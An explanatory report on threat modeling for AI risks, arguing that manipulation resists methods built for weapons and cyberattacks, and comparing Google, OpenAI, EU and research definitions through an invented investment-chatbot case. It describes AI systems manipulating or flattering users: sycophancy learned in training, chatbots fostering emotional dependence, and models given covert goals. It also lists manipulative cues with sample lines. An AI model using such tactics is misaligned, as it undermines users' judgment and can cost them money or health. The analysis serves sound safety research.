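# Threat modeling for diffuse AI harms: why manipulation resists methods built for weapons

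## How threat modeling works for weapons, and what a diffuse harm is

Threat modeling is a way to work out in advance who might cause a serious harm, which steps they would have to take, and where a defender could stop them. It comes from computer security and national security. AI developers now use it to decide when a model is capable enough to help someone cause a disaster, and so needs stronger safeguards. They publish the rules for that decision in severe-risk frameworks, which explain how a company finds, measures and limits the gravest risks of its models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

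The method grew out of work on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and developers have since tried to apply it to manipulation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a threat-model section for harmful manipulation alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists manipulation among its risk categories, but OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other categories and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. A method that begins with an incident is hard to apply to manipulation, which can reach millions of people without producing any incident an investigator could date.

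### From a feared outcome to a capability threshold

The analyst starts with the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum recommends beginning with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and finding candidates by studying past catastrophes, surveying experts and holding workshops. Someone then has to set the framework's severity floor, the least damage that counts as severe. This floor can vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

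A threat model also specifies the actor, because how much an AI model helps depends on who is using it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers who tried chemical and biological scenarios on one of the company's models found that it might save time for technically trained users, while people with less training got little from it and were sometimes worse off. Developers therefore include an actor in most of their thresholds. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the field. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such thresholds generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, although those groups could do the greatest harm. In a few thresholds,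 the actor is the AI system itself, carrying out an entire attack with no person involved.

The analyst then breaks the route into steps. Reactor engineers did something similar in the 1970s with fault trees. A fault tree puts the accident, such as a melted core, at the top and branches downward through the combinations of failures that could cause it, to parts such as pumps and valves whose failure rates engineers know. In computer security, the defense company Lockheed Martin drew up the cyber kill chain, which divides an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation of a flaw, installation, command and control, and the attacker's intended action.

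If an attacker must succeed at every step in such a chain, and the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example with four steps, an actor whose chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 succeeds overall about 3 times in 100. Help that makes the first step certain raises this only to 3.6 in 100, while help that raises the last step from 0.05 to 0.5 increases it tenfold, to about 32 in 100. The last step is the bottleneck, the point at which most people fail, so a developer can learn more about whether a model is dangerous by testing for help there than by testing everywhere.

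A model's uplift is how much it adds at the bottleneck compared with a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, experts got generally accurate, actionable answers about nuclear threats, but Google judged the uplift minimal because the answers contained little that wasn't already on the web.

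Threat modeling in biology follows the same steps. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides the route to a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and compares people who had only the internet with people who also had a model. OpenAI now suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is hands-on laboratory know-how, so it ran four tests of that know-how in its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6. In three of the tests, it set the threshold at about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The models passed the threshold in three of the four tests, and OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

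The last step turns the scenario into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which set safeguards become mandatory. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to open such a path. The minimum matters because a lower threshold would require safeguards for models that cannot contribute to the disaster, while a higher one would let through models that can. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, since it should lack the capabilities that the severe scenarios require. But if the analyst has missed a path, a model can stay below every threshold and still be dangerous.

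Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the actor, the route, the comparison and the outcome, which is nearly the whole procedure. A model reaches it if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Applying the threshold still takes much judgment. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have no shared definition of "significant" uplift, and that it is still an open question how much evidence is needed to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

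Developers could base the trigger on something other than capability. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always make a model riskier. A limit on risk itself, expressed as likelihood and severity, would be the most direct but the hardest to apply reliably, because it requires estimates of events that have not happened. For cyber risk, most companies have settled on capability as a compromise. They can test for it before release, and it tracks danger better than computing power does.

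### Pricing a cyberattack phase by phase

The most concrete version of the method is the cyber model behind the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, including targeted ransomware, data theft, state espionage and self-spreading worms, and divided each into the seven phases of the kill chain. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated the cost of each phase. Google also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

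Those two estimates allow a rough calculation of how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. If phase *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* and AI can take over a share *a<sub>i</sub>* of it at negligible expense, the total cost falls from Σ*c<sub>i</sub>* to Σ*c<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*). The reduction is largest when an expensive phase is also easy to automate. Google used its modeling to interpret the results of capability tests and to estimate how well its safeguards would work.

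For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) selected thirteen damaging attacks since 2010 and asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what a median-skilled colleague would need to repeat them without AI. The experts estimated ranges of working days and direct expenses for each phase, and a second expert reviewed or commented on every case. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

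Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Installation accounted for about 3%. Based on these averages, a model that automated half of weaponization would reduce the resources needed for a typical attack by 18%, while fully automating installation would reduce them by about 3%.

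The average cost of the final phase was $525,000, but only $16,500 when the researchers left out one case, the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues call the quantification subjective and dependent on context. Famous attacks also provide little evidence about the people who gave up halfway, who are the ones a bottleneck stops. Still, an outsider can dispute each estimate separately and see how much the conclusion would change if one of them were wrong.

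Developers also use the threat model to decide what to test. Google built hacking challenges around the skills these attacks require, and set an alert threshold below the capability threshold to warn that a model may be close to reaching it. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack, and Google concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company judged that its model Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold.

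### What the method takes for granted

All of this rests on five assumptions, which developers of weapons threat models seldom need to state.

Threat modeling for weapons requires an identifiable actor, meaning a person or system with a goal and a level of skill, because the analyst can't assess uplift without knowing whom the model helps. A general description such as "a novice with a basic technical background" is enough, and the actor need not be a named group.

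The route to harm has to be a sequence of steps with bottlenecks. OpenAI tracks a category of risk closely only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Both the biological tests and the cyber cost model depend on some steps being much harder than others. If every step were easy, or if nobody could identify the steps, evaluators would have no particular ability to test for and no minimal set to define.

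The harm has to be a discrete event, such as a pathogen release, a blackout or a detonation. OpenAI's legal framework explicitly counts deaths and losses "arising from a single incident". Its *Preparedness Framework* is a little more flexible, because a tracked harm must be either immediately felt or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm could therefore qualify if nobody could reverse it.

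Threat modeling needs a baseline without AI. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be "net new", meaning that the actor could not already bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with older tools. To apply the test, an analyst must know what people could do with those tools and be able to find or imagine a group that still relies on them.

Finally, investigators must be able to trace the damage back to its cause. The cyber cost model exists because security firms examine breaches afterwards and record what the intruder did in each phase. Rodriguez and colleagues could also draw on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Without such records, the experts would have had no attack steps whose costs they could estimate, and developers could not learn from experience that a threat model was wrong.

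Weapons do not meet these conditions perfectly. Google calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because historical data is lacking. Much of the relevant information about nuclear weapons is classified, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Google has also applied the method beyond weapons, to the risk that AI will speed up AI research. It found those threat models too abstract and too new to quantify, so it set the thresholds by overall judgment instead. In the weapons cases, though, the gaps are mostly gaps in knowledge, and analysts can define what would count as an attack even when they cannot estimate how likely one is.

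### Harms that break the assumptions

A diffuse harm consists of many small or slow effects on many people, with no single identifying event, place or culprit. It breaks several of the method's five assumptions at once, not just one. Analysts can still model a cyberattack whose attackers aren't identified, because it has phases, a date and a trail of logs.

A diffuse harm can be any size, because the definition concerns how the harm is spread. Suppose a widely used product contributes to sixty deaths, scattered across a dozen countries over a year. That is more than the fifty deaths in OpenAI's legal framework, but the deaths don't arise from a single incident, and perhaps nobody would think to add them up.

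Manipulation is the main example. Official definitions differ, but most describe influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The table compares manipulation's typical, widespread form with three risks for which developers have built threat models.

| What the method needs | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable actor | A novice or an expert seeking a weapon | An attacker of stated skill, or an autonomous system | A group with large resources | A state, a firm or a fraudster; sometimes no one who intends harm |
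| A sequence with bottlenecks | Five stages; laboratory know-how is a suspected obstacle | Seven phases; weaponization and reconnaissance cost most | Fissile material, special equipment, classified expertise | No agreed sequence, and no step that stops most people |
| A discrete event | Release of an agent | Intrusion, theft or outage | Detonation or release of radiation | Often none; beliefs and habits shift gradually |
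| A baseline without AI | The internet and older tools | The cost of the same attack without AI | Open literature; the rest is classified | Advertising, propaganda and ordinary persuasion, already everywhere |
| Damage that leads back to a cause | Outbreak investigation, with difficulty | Logs and malware, though culprits may hide | Physical traces of the material | Hard to separate from everything else that influenced the person |

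The nuclear column shows why a missing step matters so much. A model can explain physics but cannot supply fissile material, so a strong physical barrier remains even if the model's answers are excellent. Manipulation has no comparable barrier, because almost anyone can try to persuade and the person being persuaded takes the last step without any special equipment. A developer looking for the one ability to test instead finds many ordinary ones, such as fluency, patience and knowledge of the listener, most of which also make a model useful.

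Harm from manipulation also builds slowly, which makes its cause harder to identify. Google cites this "lower velocity" in recommending how tightly to guard a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, which the company labels exploratory. Slowness gives society more time to respond than an epidemic or a blackout would, but by the time anyone can measure the damage, many other things will have influenced the same people.

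A harm can involve deception without being diffuse. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious file or giving up a password, is one of the seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues chose for their cyber benchmark. It fits the kill chain because the deception is one step toward an intrusion that has a date and a victim. Large-scale fraud falls between phishing and a fully diffuse harm. One of Meta's cyber thresholds, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, covers widespread economic damage from scams that rely on long exchanges with the victim. The damage is spread over many people, but each loss has an amount and usually a bank record.

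## Defining manipulation closely enough to assess it

A threat model starts from an outcome that everyone involved can recognize. This is easy for a pathogen, because a laboratory can identify the organism, and releasing it is dangerous whatever the releaser's motive or manner. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes biological and similar risks in terms of the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of weapons or materials. These are all things people do with a physical object.

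Influence has no equivalent of the organism in a biological weapon. The same words, "You should move your savings", can be sound advice, a sales pitch or a step in a fraud. To tell these apart, an assessor has to know whether the claims behind the advice are true, what the speaker is hiding and what state the listener is in. The code's glossary defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs, but it has no entry for manipulation.

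### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Google's work on manipulation builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion, since coercion works through threats or other irresistible incentives. It divides persuasion into manipulation and rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

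Under their definition, a model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in ways likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Without the last condition the definition would be far too broad, since people rely on shortcuts all the time, such as trusting a doctor's word. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator plants a false belief, but making someone feel guilty enough to agree can be manipulative without any falsehood.

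The distinction rests on work by philosophers who do not all agree. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is intentional and covert, and that it exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the claim that it must be covert. J. S. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, because the person is never aware of it, from influence that counters reason, because it stirs an emotion the person notices but acts on anyway. Robert Noggle calls manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, which means it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a friend who shames someone into seeing a doctor may have done the right thing on balance and still have wronged them a little.

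Intention causes the most trouble when the manipulator may be a machine. El-Sayed and colleagues leave it out of their definition of manipulative outputs, which depends only on what the output is likely to do. An evaluator can therefore classify a transcript without first deciding whether a language model can intend anything. Some of the same researchers later turned to measurement in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. That word raises the question of intention again, although their tests still count features of the text.

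### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's autonomy, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the loss, illness or other damage that follows. Manipulation always causes process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting choice is bad for the person or someone else. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system uses good arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

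El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process. They argue that companies had mostly governed outcomes, which depend heavily on context. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are harmful. In addition, a long two-way conversation lets a model adjust its approach in steps too small to notice. The reason most useful for threat modeling is that process is easier to study, because fewer other causes interfere. An evaluator can read what a model wrote without working out everything else that influenced the listener.

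They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because a person with impaired judgment will tend to make worse choices. That is plausible but empirical. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model prompted to manipulate more often did not reliably change more minds.

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues count eight manipulative cues. They chose these from the longer 2024 list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Here each cue has an invented line from a chatbot selling an investment:

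- appeals to guilt ("your children will end up supporting you")
- appeals to fear ("inflation will eat everything you have")
- othering and maligning ("bankers despise people like you")
- inducing doubt in one's environment ("your bank is hiding things from you")
- inducing doubt in one's perception ("you're misremembering what you agreed to")
- false promises ("you can't lose")
- social conformity pressure ("everyone your age has already switched")
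- false urgency or scarcity ("the offer closes tonight")

Flattery is missing from the eight, although El-Sayed and colleagues discuss both flattery and sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user whether or not the user is right) as ways to build trust that manipulation can later exploit. Fake expertise and cherry-picking are missing too. A model that persuades people by agreeing with them, or by telling them only the facts that support its case, could score zero.

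The cues are also hard to apply. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model label the transcripts and checked its labels against people's. On clear examples, the model was right about 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies, many of them borderline, it matched ordinary raters only 57% of the time. When experts labeled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement was slightly below chance with the ordinary raters and only slightly above chance with the model. Part of the difficulty is that a cue can be present without manipulation. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer appeals to fear but also gives the patient a good reason to stop.

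### What the official definitions cover

Regulators and companies have added conditions of their own, and small differences in wording decide which cases a developer has to model.

The EU code of practice covers the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Since the code lists persuasion without qualification, only the word "distortion" separates unfair influence from fair influence. "Strategic" and "targeting" both imply a plan, so the definition leaves out effects that nobody planned. It sets no minimum amount of damage, but it also leaves out influence on a few ordinary people at a time.

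Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, all the conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

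The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission would weigh the harm's severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, along with the vulnerability of the people affected. A large number of victims counts toward significance, but the Commission adds that the individual effects should be "material and significant in each case", which seems to put a small loss to each of a million people outside the ban. A changed belief that leads to no decision is also outside it. Political influence fits the ban awkwardly, because the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it treats damage to society as something that may compound them.

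Google's framework instead describes a model. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if its interactions with people allow it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings that Google has identified as high-stakes, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold is limited to interactions with the model, it leaves out propaganda that a model writes and people read elsewhere. Google also classifies the threshold under misuse, so it does not clearly cover harm that arises without a misuser.

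Google DeepMind's public explanation, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), defines harmful manipulation differently, as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". This definition requires a harmful choice. An attempt that fails, or that happens to leave the person better off, counts as manipulation for Akbulut and colleagues but not for King, although the two texts describe the same research. King contrasts harmful manipulation with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. Accurate facts that lead someone to a bad choice fit neither category.

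OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shortens the EU code's phrase to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", leaving out "or beliefs". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The word "including" before the examples allows for others, but OpenAI does not mention the high-stakes decision-makers or personalized targeting that the EU code names, and nothing in its wording points to fraud against individuals or to a chatbot's effect on its own users.

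### Three situations under one name

The definitions diverge partly because "manipulation" covers three situations that call for different threat models.

The case of AI manipulation closest to a weapons attack is a person using AI to manipulate others. The analyst can describe the actor, ask what the model adds and look for steps that are hard without it. The EU code's "enabling", Google's misuse category and OpenAI's list of campaigns all fit this case best. A propagandist may ask a model for text that other people will read, or a company may give a chatbot a hidden goal and let it talk to customers. Akbulut and colleagues tested only the chatbot form, giving a model a covert goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative cues, and having it talk to volunteers.

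When a model flatters users or makes them attached to it without being told to, there may be no attacker. The user is the person harmed, so an analyst can't ask how much the model adds to someone's plan. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how training can cause this, since developers often reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. The researchers cite work by Jerry Wei and colleagues in which larger models were more likely to agree with users, even about wrong sums. Chatbots can also claim to feel empathy, emotional dependence or romantic interest. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. A threat model for such cases has to cover why the behavior appears, how often it appears unprompted and which users are most exposed.

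Of the official definitions, only the AI Act's clearly covers this second situation. The Commission does not require that any human intended the manipulation, and it recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which can lead to suicidal behavior. But the Commission would not count manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider had taken appropriate precautions, and it accepts companion apps that are simply engaging.

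Social change that nobody intends is even harder to classify as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a user doubts that humans cause climate change, and then shows the user less that contradicts this view. The effect is trivial in one conversation, but across hundreds of millions of users it could leave a society with fewer shared facts, even if no company or model aimed for that. Some versions involve no manipulation at all. Honest assistants that give everyone the same reasonable advice might narrow the range of opinion, and no transcript would contain a manipulative cue. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on one person and one model only partly address effects on society. To assess those effects, an analyst would have to model institutions and populations over years, as researchers do when they study gradual disempowerment, the slow loss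 of human influence over society. Stretching "manipulation" to cover such change would obscure the need for a separate threat model.

### One chatbot under every definition

Suppose an investment app's chatbot persuades a 70-year-old customer to move $40,000 from a savings account into a risky fund run by the app's owner. The chatbot gives her accurate figures, but it also falsely tells her that the offer closes tonight and that most people her age have already switched. The fund then falls by 30% and she loses $12,000.

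Two variations help separate the definitions. In one, the chatbot uses the same tricks on a million customers, who lose $50 each. In the other, it uses no tricks, gives a million customers accurate facts and sound reasons, and discloses the owner's interest, but they lose $12,000 each when the market turns.

| Definition | One customer, tricked, loses $12,000 | A million customers, tricked, lose $50 each | A million customers, honestly advised, lose $12,000 each |
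|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Manipulation, with process and outcome harm | The same, for every customer | Rational persuasion, with outcome harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Ban probably applies | Ban probably does not apply, because each loss is small | Lawful persuasion |
| EU code of practice | Outside: one customer is not a large population | Probably inside | Unclear: persuasion of a large population, but perhaps no distortion |
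| Google's threshold | Far below severe scale | Depends on whether $50 million counts as severe | Severe losses, but doubtful that the ability is manipulative |
| King | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | In neither category |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Outside | No influence campaign, and losses below $1 billion | Losses of $12 billion, but no campaign to manipulate |

The customer who lost $12,000 has the clearest complaint, but the three definitions written for severe risks would not cover her case. If the chatbot had singled her out because of her age, a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them deceptive investment schemes. Losses would reach OpenAI's $1 billion figure only if more than 83,000 customers each lost $12,000, or 20 million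 each lost $50, and someone treated all those conversations as a single incident.

The worst financial outcome in the table comes from honest advice. A definition of manipulation based only on results would rank that advice above both cases of trickery, while one based only on method would exclude it, so whoever sets the definition has to decide which of these is the mistake.

### Whether the line is only a value judgment

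True and well-argued content can shift beliefs as far as trickery does. Akbulut and colleagues cite two large studies that support this. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual content did more to make political chatbots persuasive than personalization or model size. Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A skeptic could argue that if the effect is the same, the line between persuasion and manipulation is a matter of taste, and calling a method manipulation only expresses disapproval of it.

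The size of an effect can't show whether the influence was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because it picks up the results of fair and unfair influence alike. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since many conversations mix the two. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. Selective use of facts makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a chatbot can pursue a hidden goal using only true statements if it leaves out the ones that point the other way. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, one version of the model had a hidden goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. Whether its replies were rational persuasion depends on how much weight one gives to the hidden goal.

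The line is still not arbitrary, because courts and regulators have long drawn similar ones. Fraud is a crime even when the victim can afford the loss. Under a doctrine called undue influence, English courts can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing another's trust, even if nobody told a lie. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and authorities don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behavior, only that it could lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so the law covers at least some cherry-picking. Because consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, it could also cover the case of the million customers who lost $50 each.

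The legal comparison answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it helps developers less than it seems to. A court usually judges one dispute after the fact, with documents and witnesses, whereas a developer has to judge a model before release, across conversations that haven't happened, with people it knows nothing about. Consumer law also governs trade, so it doesn't cover most political argument. Even the Commission's account of lawful persuasion includes the test that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, which many honest sellers would fail. The law can still give developers questions to ask about a conversation: whether the claims were true, whether the speaker hid an interest, and whether the listener was in a position to weigh the matter. The low agreement among raters suggests that people will sometimes answer these questions differently.

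### Why Google's threshold counts only outcomes

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the manipulation threshold in September 2025. Its researchers treat process harm as a wrong in itself, but the threshold requires expected harm at severe scale because Google derives each threshold in the framework from a path to severe harm. A case where someone is manipulated but loses nothing is not on such a path. Google also says the framework adds to its other safety practices, which are meant to deal with lesser risks.

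The choice is also practical. In the public-policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues examined, about 9% of the model's replies contained at least one cue even when nobody had told it to use them. If one such reply were enough to trigger the framework, Google would have to apply safeguards meant for catastrophes to ordinary pushiness, and the threshold would no longer identify the dangerous models.

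But the outcome-only wording leaves out the wrong done to people whom a model manipulates without serious loss, however many there are. It also leaves out the model's behavior, which is the part of manipulation that developers can observe most directly before release. Akbulut and colleagues note that evaluators can reliably capture what a model does before deployment, whereas its effects in the world have yet to happen. They could not ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they had volunteers divide an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, then offered them the chance to stake a small bonus on their choice. To get from a result like that to "additional expected harm at severe scale", Google has to estimate how many people would encounter such a model, in what circumstances, and how much they would lose.

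## Deciding whether manipulation belongs in a severe-risk framework

Before a developer attempts an estimate like that, it has to decide whether manipulation belongs in its severe-risk framework. Including a risk commits the developer to the whole procedure, from threat model to safeguards. It may still work on a risk it leaves out, but without that commitment.

Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in a severe-risk framework, and so do lawmakers. OpenAI included persuasion in its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. The EU code of practice requires developers to assess manipulation, while California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) defines catastrophe in a way that nearly always excludes manipulation.

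### Persuasion against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's April 2025 revision sets five criteria for its Tracked Categories, the capabilities it watches most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these criteria partly on ones Meta had published. It has not said whether persuasion meets each criterion, so the judgments below come from applying its wording, with biological weapons as the comparison.

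| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Met | Met, if a pathway in outline is enough |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Met, through proxies | Not met so far |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Met | Arguable |
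| Net new | An outcome this actor could not reach, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Met for novices | Arguable, and different for different actors |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Met | Not met for ordinary persuasion; arguable for very strong persuasion |

A pathway from persuasion to mass death is easy to describe. For example, a campaign run with AI during an epidemic could talk people out of a vaccine, and some of them could catch the disease and die. OpenAI's wording requires only that such a pathway can be identified, so persuasion meets the criterion unless the company wants every step specified well enough to test. It did not ask for that for AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration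 "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is a less specific pathway than the vaccine example.

OpenAI did test for persuasion, and according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category. But manipulation more clearly fails the measurement criterion, which asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A test of laboratory know-how covers an obstacle that a would-be attacker has to get past, whereas a test showing that a model shifts survey opinions by a few points is weak evidence about whether it could cause thousands of deaths. That also depends on who hears the model, who is arguing the other side, and whether people act on what they say they believe.

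Whether persuasion can reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, depends on whether one counts the harm from a single deception or the total across many. Suppose a disease kills one in every thousand unvaccinated people it infects, and a vaccine would have prevented all those deaths. To cause 2,000 deaths, an anti-vaccine campaign would have to dissuade two million people who all then became infected. A dishonest investment chatbot that cost each victim $12,000 would need about 17 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. Such numbers are conceivable for services with hundreds of millions of users.

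A distorted election, one of the outcomes people most often fear from AI persuasion, can't be measured on this scale because it kills nobody directly and has no monetary value. An analyst could count the deaths or losses that followed from the winner's actions in office, but that would add a long and speculative link to the threat model.

The "net new" criterion excludes less persuasion than it first appears to, because OpenAI asks whether the same actor could have achieved the outcome before, at the same scale and cost, not whether anyone ever has. Propaganda and fraud are old, so a state with a large media operation gains little that is new by this standard, but a small group may gain a lot. Ten million half-hour conversations, each adapted to the listener, would keep 2,500 people busy full-time for a year and cost about $100 million at $20 an hour. A government could have paid for that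 in 2021. A dozen activists could not have, though they might manage it with a chatbot. Because the criterion concerns the outcome, the conversations count only if they achieve something that the same activists couldn't have achieved with a viral video.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the hardest one for persuasion to meet. An engineered epidemic also unfolds over weeks, but nobody can reverse its release. Beliefs usually change slowly, other people can argue back, and voters can often remove a government at the next election. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a developer has good reason to leave out a harm that society can deal with after it starts. But he objects that persuasion can disable the remedy. People may not want to undo an influence that has worked on them, and a persuasive enough model could convince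 them that it wasn't dangerously persuasive.

That argument works best for a model far more persuasive than current evidence shows models to be. When a model changes the minds of a few people in a hundred, their relatives, opponents and local journalists remain unpersuaded and can respond. At the top level of OpenAI's old persuasion scale, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Mowshowitz thinks the trouble starts well below that level, but he doesn't estimate where.

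### The dispute over the removal

OpenAI wrote that its framework concerns risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they fail. Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But OpenAI's mention of severe harm, with a footnote to the death and damage figures, suggests that the minimum severity requirement is at least as likely an explanation.

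OpenAI also argued that other measures suit the problem better, since many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a technical standard for recording the origin of media, and it supported state legislation on that subject in Florida and California. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI said it would also keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

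These measures address part of the problem. A provenance record can help expose a faked video, but a person talking to a chatbot usually knows that a machine wrote the words, and the record can't show whether those words are manipulative. Usage rules work against customers the company can monitor and exclude. None of the measures commits OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

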